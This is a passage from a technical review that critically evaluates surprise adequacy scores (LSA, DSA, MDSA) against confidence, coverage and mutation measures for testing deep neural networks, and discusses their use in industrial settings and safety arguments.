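DSA found nearly twice as many errors as Gini, and the rankings changed little between kinds of shift. Confidence outperformed DSA on the other two goals but was not the best choice for either.

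The estimated accuracy was off by 73 points mostly because the model got about 84% of the inputs DSA selected wrong, and Zhang and colleagues used the unweighted accuracy on those inputs as the estimate. This does not contradict the code study, where the estimates accounted for how the inputs were chosen.

The poor retraining result comes largely from two sets of newer Android apps, on which accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. For Android, Zhang and colleagues found that retraining on the selected inputs alone usually worked better than adding them to the old training data. The model had misclassified nearly all of the inputs DSA selected, so it may have lost much of what it had learned about ordinary apps. Without these two sets, DSA's average gain would be about 2.2 points, still below Gini's 3.9.

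### Too many errors on binary tasks

DSA's lead in finding errors calls for caution because it comes mainly from two-class tasks and shifted data. On the three ordinary digit test sets, DSA found an average of 61.2 errors and Gini found 60.8. In the four ordinary film-review settings, 93% to 99% of the reviews DSA selected were misclassified, compared with 48% to 55% of those Gini selected.

Gini's rate is expected, because it picks the reviews the model is least certain about, and a binary classifier is wrong about half the time near its decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's success to closeness to the boundary, but this can't explain a rate above 90%. If the figures were right, reversing the prediction on every selected review would make almost all of them correct.

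The activations could in principle contain information that the last layer fails to use. But in the comparison of 100 networks described earlier, DSA was worse than maximum probability at finding errors on the same collection of film reviews. Zhang and colleagues could have obtained rates like theirs if their program computed DSA using each input's correct class instead of its predicted class. That is only a guess, since they leave the implementation details to their online repository. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that surprise finds errors better than confidence does.

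### Many errors or many kinds of error

A developer learns less from a hundred errors with the same cause than from ten errors with different causes. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the misclassified inputs by their features and counted the clusters. To check that a cluster represents one fault, they retrained models on 85% of the inputs in a cluster. For film reviews, accuracy rose by an average of 79 points on the rest of that cluster and by 16 points on other clusters.

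DSA found the most clusters on average, but not on film reviews. With a transformer model on the ordinary reviews, DSA's selections contained 119 errors in 2.5 clusters, while random sampling found 18 errors in 3.75 clusters. DAT did best, with 31 errors in 7.5 clusters. It uses an out-of-distribution detector to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, then picks the familiar ones by Gini and the unfamiliar ones at random.

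The gap was larger for selections of 500 to 1,000 reviews. On average, DSA found 610 errors, which fell into 2.7 clusters, while DAT found 193, which fell into 16.7. Ranking by any single score tends to pick inputs that are alike, because inputs with similar activations get similar scores. DAT uses novelty to decide which inputs to treat differently, not to rank them.

### Networks without a softmax

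Neither softmax confidence nor DSA is available for a network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle. For such networks, Guerriero and colleagues used LSA and the reconstruction errors of two autoencoders.

Regression models also have alternatives to novelty scores, but these take extra computation. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, list Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles among the methods that cover regression. An ensemble requires training and running several networks. For dropout on steering networks, *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used 64 passes per image in simulation but only 16 on a small physical car, which let the car process about 20 images a second. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) covers ensembles of 2 to 120 steering networks. MDSA would need only one pass,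 so it could take less computation than either method here.

The network can also learn to predict its own variance. For each image x it outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

where y is the correct angle. A large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the first term makes it costly to claim a large variance everywhere. In *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021), letting the variance depend on the image lowered the test loss of a steering network from −2.00 to −2.76. That corresponds to giving the correct angle roughly twice the probability density. There can be a cost in accuracy, however: *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that a steering network trained this way predicted good variances but worse angles, while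 an ensemble did the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues tested LSA on steering but did not compare it with any of these alternatives. Over eight settings, LSA found an average of 45 errors among 125 images, compared with 38 for random sampling and 66 for neuron coverage, which also uses activations. They averaged the counts over 11 error thresholds. The lowest threshold, 0 degrees, makes almost every prediction an error and adds about 11 to every figure. LSA did not always find more errors than random sampling. On ordinary road images, it found 72 errors for one network, where random sampling found 39, but only 17 for another, where random sampling found 27.

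The closest test here of whether novelty adds information is in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023). The researchers checked how often the correct value fell inside the intervals predicted by networks that output a variance. On six synthetic datasets, the intervals were well calibrated only for the two without a distribution shift. The researchers then added a novelty score much like LSA, which let the network abstain when an input's features had low density under the training data. With this filter, the intervals were almost perfectly calibrated on all six datasets, so novelty clearly added information that the predicted variance lacked.

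The filter worked less well on six real-world datasets, where the network often remained far too confident. Adding an ensemble gave the best calibration but also the most abstentions. Real shifts may change the correct answer without making the features look unusual, and a density score can't detect that.

As with classifiers, a method that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be better at predicting errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies networks that replace engineering simulations, including one tested on wing angles beyond those in its training data. Uncertainty from a Gaussian process, which usually grows away from the training data, detected these unfamiliar angles with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.773 for dropout. But its correlation with the size of the error at those angles was 0.638, close to dropout's 0.625. Neither Gaussian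 process uncertainty nor dropout is a surprise score, so this is only indirect evidence about LSA or MDSA.

### Reports from companies

The most detailed industrial evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' driving study with Hyundai. For each class, such as lane or vehicle, they averaged the surprise of its pixels in an image and compared this average with how well the predicted area matched the labelled one. The rank correlation between MDSA and this match was between −0.46 and −0.72 for lanes, road markers, road and vehicles, so more surprising images tended to have worse predictions. Images with complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night received high scores.

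Kim and colleagues then simulated skipping the least surprising images when labelling. When they skipped half the images, the predicted areas for vehicles, lanes and road markers overlapped the correct areas by less than 50% in fewer than 5% of the skipped images. They conclude that using surprise to choose images could halve the labelling cost with little loss. But they did not test whether average confidence, which can be calculated from the network's softmax for each pixel, would have chosen the images just as well.

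Retraining gave less support to surprise. Starting from 16,750 images, they added sets of high-surprise, low-surprise or random images and measured the overlap for vehicle bodies:

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Each kind of image ranked first once, and Kim and colleagues trained only one network for each condition. They cautiously suggest that high-surprise images help most when a developer can add only a few, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

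*Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, tried surprise adequacy as a guide for collecting more data. The team compared it with several other metrics and chose one by Pleiss and colleagues, partly because the surprise calculations did not scale to Axis's datasets, which contain roughly 100,000 to 10 million images. Another Axis team, which develops software for counting people, reviewed 180 studies with researchers and did not consider surprise relevant to its own work.

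Song and colleagues give no measurements to support Axis's decision and do not say which surprise score the team tried. If it was LSA, switching to MDSA might solve the speed problem. At Hyundai, MDSA processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with about 250 for LSA, and their rankings were nearly identical. The decision is also little help in comparing surprise with confidence, because Axis had not yet considered the confidence and uncertainty scores in the study by Byun and colleagues. Neither company's report covers a monitor running in a finished product, where false alarms and missed failures would have direct consequences.

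## What the evidence means for surprise as a test adequacy criterion

Kim and colleagues proposed surprise adequacy for judging whole test sets, but most experiments on it score single inputs. A score can rank inputs well and still be a poor measure of a test set, because a test set can be good in several ways.

### Three claims about a test set

A developer who calls a test set adequate could mean that it contains many inputs the model is likely to get wrong. This is useful when labels are expensive and the aim is to find errors quickly. The developer could also mean that the set covers the conditions the model will meet in use, or that it would expose faults if the model had any. In the last case, a good result is a reason to trust the model.

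Finding errors and estimating accuracy can be conflicting aims. When Zhang and colleagues selected inputs by DSA, they found many errors, but their unweighted estimate of accuracy was useless. A test set that mirrors everyday use may miss a serious fault because it contains too few rare inputs.

The available measures support different claims. One is the mutation score, which measures how well a test set distinguishes a network from altered copies of it, called mutants.

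| Measure | Contains many likely errors | Spans the conditions of use | Would expose faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average confidence | Yes, for most classifiers | No | No |
| High average novelty | Sometimes, mainly with unfamiliar inputs | No | No |
| Surprise coverage | No | Only the range of distances from the training data | Not directly |
| Similar surprise values in test and field data | No | In part | No |
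| Mutation score | No | No | Yes, for faults like the ones injected |

### Ten inputs or ten thousand

Suppose a tester divides the DSA range into ten buckets, and the model's error rate rises steadily from 1% in the least surprising bucket to 10% in the most surprising. Set A has one input in each bucket. Set B has 10,000 inputs, split evenly across the five least surprising buckets.

| | Set A | Set B |
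|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 10,000 |
| Buckets filled | 10 | 5 |
| Surprise coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Expected errors | 0.55 | 300 |

Set A has full coverage, but there is a 57% chance that the model makes no errors on it. Adding five inputs to set B, one for each empty bucket, would double its coverage but raise the expected number of errors only from 300 to 300.4.

One input is enough to fill a bucket, but a model that gets half the inputs in that bucket wrong still has an even chance of getting that one right. If the model gets all of n randomly chosen inputs from the bucket right, the tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate there is below about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 inputs per bucket.

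Buckets also ignore the direction in which an input differs from the training data. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the traces (2, 5), (2, −5) and (7, 0) are all 5 units from the mean of class 1, so MDSA puts them in the same bucket. For a driving network, foggy images and images with glare could have the same surprise value, and a test set with many foggy images but none with glare would still fill the bucket.

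### Why rising coverage proves little

Kim and colleagues tested surprise coverage by starting with the 10,000 ordinary test images of each dataset and adding 1,000 adversarial images at a time, each batch from a different attack. They compared it with existing criteria such as k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range of activations into sections and counts how many the test set reaches:

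| Test set | DSA coverage, MNIST | Neuron sections, MNIST | DSA coverage, CIFAR-10 | Neuron sections, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 46.0% | 68.4% | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| FGSM added | 56.1% | 71.0% | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| BIM-A added | 65.0% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 29.5% |
| BIM-B added | 67.2% | 75.8% | 80.9% | 34.1% |
| JSMA added | 70.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% | 34.3% |
| C&W added | 72.3% | 77.4% | 84.1% | 34.4% |

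With fixed bounds, coverage can't fall when a test set grows, so Kim and colleagues could only test how much it would rise. They had no control set with the same number of extra ordinary images. The first 1,000 adversarial digits filled 101 new buckets, after 10,000 ordinary digits had filled only 460, so adversarial images probably do reach surprise values that ordinary ones rarely have. But the AUROCs for adversarial images had already shown this, and it isn't evidence that a set with 72.3% coverage is a better test than one with 46.0%.

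Kim and colleagues also wanted surprise coverage to agree with existing criteria, because otherwise it might be measuring something other than diversity. They found that it correlated with all of them except the simplest form of neuron coverage. However, any two quantities that can only go up will tend to rise together as a test set grows, so the number of images would have correlated with neuron coverage too.

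Neuron coverage is also a poor standard for validating surprise. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors or faults a test set reveals. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

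A search that targets one coverage criterion can also raise coverage on others. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) repeatedly altered images with effects such as fog and blur, using one of seven coverage criteria to guide each search. Searches guided by LSA or MDSA coverage did about as well on the other criteria as searches that targeted those criteria directly. Retraining on the resulting images also improved robustness by similar amounts whichever criterion guided the search. Surprise coverage was faster, though. A search took about two and a half hours with LSA or MDSA coverage and more than two days with k-multisection neuron coverage. That speed is a good reason to use surprise coverage to generate test images, but not to use it to decide when a test set is good enough.

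### The upper bound and irrelevant inputs

The same test set can get very different coverage depending on the upper bound. Five inputs with DSA values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.90, 1.30 and 2.60 fill three of ten buckets if the bound is 2, four if it is 4 and two if it is 20. Kim and colleagues chose LSA bounds of 150 and 5 by hand for two steering networks trained on the same driving data, so 50% coverage on one has no clear relation to 50% on the other.

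Choosing the bound automatically can cause a different problem. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), who include two of the inventors of surprise adequacy, argue that a coverage criterion should have a known maximum, should never fall when a tester adds inputs and should not depend on the order of the inputs. They criticise neural coverage, a criterion based on how activations vary together, because it has no maximum and can fall when a tester adds inputs. Counting only the inputs that raise it prevents such falls but makes the result depend on the order of the inputs.

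Surprise coverage meets these requirements if the tester fixes the bounds in advance. It can fail the first if the upper bound comes from the test data, as it did for Weiss and Tonella. For example, ten inputs with DSA values of 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9 fill all ten buckets when the bound is 1.9. Adding one input with a DSA of 20 raises the bound to 20 and puts the original ten inputs in the lowest bucket, so coverage drops from 100% to 20%.

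A bound is also supposed to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as pictures of shoes in a test set for a digit classifier, but relevant inputs can be surprising too. DSA and MDSA were high both for clothing shown to digit classifiers and for corrupted digits, which are legitimate test inputs. A bound low enough to exclude the clothing would probably exclude some of those digits. Meaningless images that score below the bound would still fill buckets.

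Testers could remove irrelevant inputs before measuring coverage. Some criteria do this with an out-of-distribution detector, but for surprise coverage the detector may remove the unusual inputs the tester wants to count. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* checked altered images with a separate autoencoder, which accepted 99.6% of them as valid. This is weak evidence that the images were realistic, because the threshold was set to reject only one in 10,000 ordinary images, so people would still need to look at a sample.

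### Studies of whole test sets

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured how surprise coverage relates to faults on eight combinations of network and image dataset. They grouped misclassified training images with similar features and treated each group as one fault, which a test set detected if it contained at least one image from the group. For each of many set sizes, they drew 300 random test sets from the training data and compared coverage with the share of faults detected.

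The rank correlation between coverage and fault detection was at least 0.99 for both LSA and DSA on every network. Most of this correlation probably comes from pooling sets of different sizes, so it is weaker support for the criterion than it appears. Suppose sets of 100 images fill about 20% of the buckets and detect about 5% of the faults, while sets of 1,000 fill about 60% and detect about 40%. Coverage and fault detection will then be strongly correlated over all the sets, even if they are unrelated among sets of the same size.

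Two other results in *TEASMA* support this explanation. A criterion computed only from the images, without the network, had correlations just as high. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues computed the mutation score as an average over inputs, so that it did not grow with the size of the set, its correlation with fault detection was below 0.1 on every network.

The clearest test is to compare sets of equal size. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) did this in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, using natural images, five networks and a way of estimating faults that the *TEASMA* study later borrowed. They concluded that coverage criteria, including LSA and DSA coverage, were not correlated with faults. Accounting for set size largely resolves the conflict between the two studies.

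Aghababaeyan and colleagues did find a positive correlation between fault detection and geometric diversity, which measures how large a volume a set of images spans in the feature space of VGG-16, a general-purpose image network. Part of this correlation may result from using VGG-16 features to group the errors into faults as well, since a set that spreads widely in that space should hit more groups. Surprise coverage did not have this advantage because it used the tested network's own activations.

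Surprise coverage might still be useful if developers work out how it relates to faults for each network separately, as Abbasishahkoo and colleagues propose. They fitted a regression on subsets of the training data and used it to predict the share of faults that subsets of the test data would detect. The typical error was 6 to 26 percentage points with DSA coverage and 5 to 12 points with the mutation score. With LSA coverage the predictions were far too low, and on two networks the actual share was about eight times the predicted one. The researchers did not test how well the number of images alone would have predicted the share of faults detected.

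Their results also show why a target of 100% makes little sense. Test sets that detected nearly all the faults had DSA coverage below 40% on two networks and below 70% on five others. Coverage got close to 100% only on ImageNet. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that none of the criteria they tested can be used to judge a test set directly.

### Mutants and altered images

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* compares surprise coverage with mutation scores. The researchers trained 129 mutants with deliberate mistakes, such as wrong labels or a bad learning rate. Their own measure, the average distance from an input's trace to the centre of its correct class, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score, compared with 0.25 for DSA coverage. The correlation for DSA coverage ranged from 0.57 on MNIST to 0.02 on SVHN. With 42 mutants, the SVHN correlation is indistinguishable from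 zero, although the paper lists it as statistically significant.

The comparison is less relevant to test adequacy than it seems, because the correlations were calculated across mutants rather than across many different test sets. The mutation score in this study is the share of inputs on which the mutant and the original network disagree. On test images that the original network classifies almost perfectly, this is nearly the same as the mutant's error rate, which would explain why plain accuracy had an even stronger correlation, of −0.95. The researchers' own measure also partly measures errors, because it uses the correct labels and misclassified inputs tend to lie far from the centre of their correct class. DSA coverage hardly changes when the model gets worse, but a measure of test quality doesn't have to change with the model's accuracy.

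The same study also altered correctly classified images until the network got them wrong, which produced three new sets per dataset:

| Dataset | Set | Images | Accuracy | DSA coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10,000 | 98.6% | 43% |
| MNIST | Altered | 12,868 to 14,129 | 3% to 4% | 57% to 61% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 26,032 | 92.8% | 62% |
| SVHN | Altered | 14,216 to 14,390 | 9% to 10% | 49% to 53% |
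| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 12,631 | 99.7% | 58% |
| Traffic signs | Altered | 13,327 to 14,476 | 1% to 2% | 77% to 80% |

On SVHN, the ordinary images had higher coverage than sets in which the network misclassified about 90% of the images. The researchers suggest that outliers in the training data distorted DSA. Size may be a simpler explanation, since the ordinary SVHN set is almost twice as large. On all three datasets, the larger sets had higher coverage, and on MNIST and the traffic signs, coverage also increased with size among the three altered sets. But size can't be the whole explanation, because one altered traffic-sign set had only about 5% more images than the ordinary set but 19 points more coverage.

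### The case for surprise coverage

A defender could reply that the SVHN result isn't a failure, because an adequacy criterion isn't supposed to predict errors. The 2026 review of neural coverage makes the same point about adequacy criteria, noting that a test set of only edge cases can expose many faults and still have low coverage. It therefore criticizes studies that assume adversarial test sets must have higher coverage than ordinary ones.

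The argument works for ordinary programs because a test suite cannot reveal a bug in a statement it never executes. Every unexecuted statement is therefore a real gap, whether or not it contains a bug. An empty surprise bucket may not be a real gap, because an input in another bucket may expose the same fault. This is presumably how some sets in the *TEASMA* study detected nearly all the faults with less than 40% coverage. An empty bucket also gives the developer little idea of what to do next. With 1,000 buckets and an upper bound of 2, it might mean that no image had a DSA between 1.304 and 1.306.

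So a criterion may be valid without predicting errors, but then it needs other evidence that it measures something important. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest building a series of test sets, each containing the previous one, and checking how a criterion's score changes as the sets detect more real or injected faults. This would be a useful test of surprise coverage if a second series grew by the same number of images without detecting more faults. Otherwise, the growing size of the test sets would again produce most of the result.

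The best reason to measure novelty is that confidence scores miss confident mistakes on atypical inputs, although the gains were small for unusual inputs from known classes. Even a large gain would only support using the novelty score itself to choose inputs. Coverage discards much of the information in that score, because filling a familiar bucket counts as much as filling a strange one, and a second strange input in the same bucket adds nothing.

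Spread may also be valuable in itself. A hundred copies of one difficult image make a poor test, even if the model is likely to get it wrong. The results for geometric diversity give this idea some support, as does Zhang and colleagues' finding that the film reviews DSA selected exposed many model errors but few kinds of error. However, surprise coverage measures spread along only one dimension, from familiar to unfamiliar, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that existing coverage criteria were not correlated with the diversity of natural images. A developer who wants variety would do better to measure it along many dimensions, or to list conditions such as weather and lighting and check each of them.

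### Coverage of confidence values

A tester could apply the same idea to softmax confidence by dividing the range of the maximum probability into buckets and counting how many the test set fills. With ten classes, this probability always lies between 0.1 and 1, so the tester doesn't have to choose an arbitrary upper bound. The calculation also takes almost no time. The studies of whole test sets described above did not include this baseline.

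Coverage based on the model's maximum predicted probability, p₁, would have some of the same faults as surprise coverage. It would grow with the size of the test set, and one input would still be enough to cover a bucket. Most predictions of an accurate network also have probabilities very close to 1, so buckets of equal width would put nearly all inputs in the top one. Buckets based on the logarithm of 1 − p₁ would spread the inputs out better.

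The test set determines whether the two kinds of coverage would reveal similar gaps. On standard test images they probably would, because DSA and confidence often pick out many of the same errors. They would differ on the shoe that a digit classifier confidently labels 8, which would share a confidence bucket with thousands of clear digits but would probably fill a high MDSA bucket. An ambiguous digit that resembles many training images would probably share an MDSA bucket with clear digits but fill a low confidence bucket.

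This suggests dividing the inputs into a grid, with three levels (low, medium and high) for both confidence and novelty. The cell with high confidence and high novelty contains the inputs that testers would overlook if they used only a confidence score. Reporting the number of inputs and errors in each cell would be much more informative than reporting how many cells are occupied. It would also directly test whether novelty predicts errors for this model when confidence is roughly fixed.

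### Surprise in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Rules about test data tend to refer to that use. For example, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Surprise measures distance from the training data, which may themselves be unrepresentative. If both the training set and the test set lack snow, surprise scores will not show that it is missing.

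Comparing the test set with data from actual use is therefore more convincing than reporting coverage. Suppose that 4% of the images recorded by a fleet of cars have an MDSA above some threshold, but only 10 of the 10,000 test images do. Even if the model gets all ten right, its error rate on such images could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, which would mean errors on about 1% of all fleet images. If the developer labels 300 randomly chosen fleet images above the threshold and the model gets them all right, the upper limit on its error rate falls to about 1% of such images, or 0.04% of all fleet images.

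In this comparison, the novelty score only identifies a group of inputs that the test set covers poorly, and the evidence about safety comes from the labelled results. The comparison would be useful even if adding novelty to confidence did not improve error prediction. It can still miss new conditions that produce familiar activations, so the developer also needs a list of conditions that does not depend on the network.

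A developer who reports a surprise score in a safety argument should state the layer, the exact formula and any bounds, and should choose them before seeing the test results. The developer should not present a coverage percentage as proof that testing is complete, or compare percentages across networks with different bounds. A rise in coverage after adding adversarial images is not evidence of safety.

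The *TEASMA* method could support a limited claim about how many known kinds of fault a test set would detect. But it assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues evaluated it only on the original test sets. It therefore can't support a claim about new conditions, where a developer would most want help from a novelty score.

A safety argument should not rely on low surprise as evidence that a prediction is correct, because LSA usually gave ambiguous digits lower surprise scores than ordinary ones.
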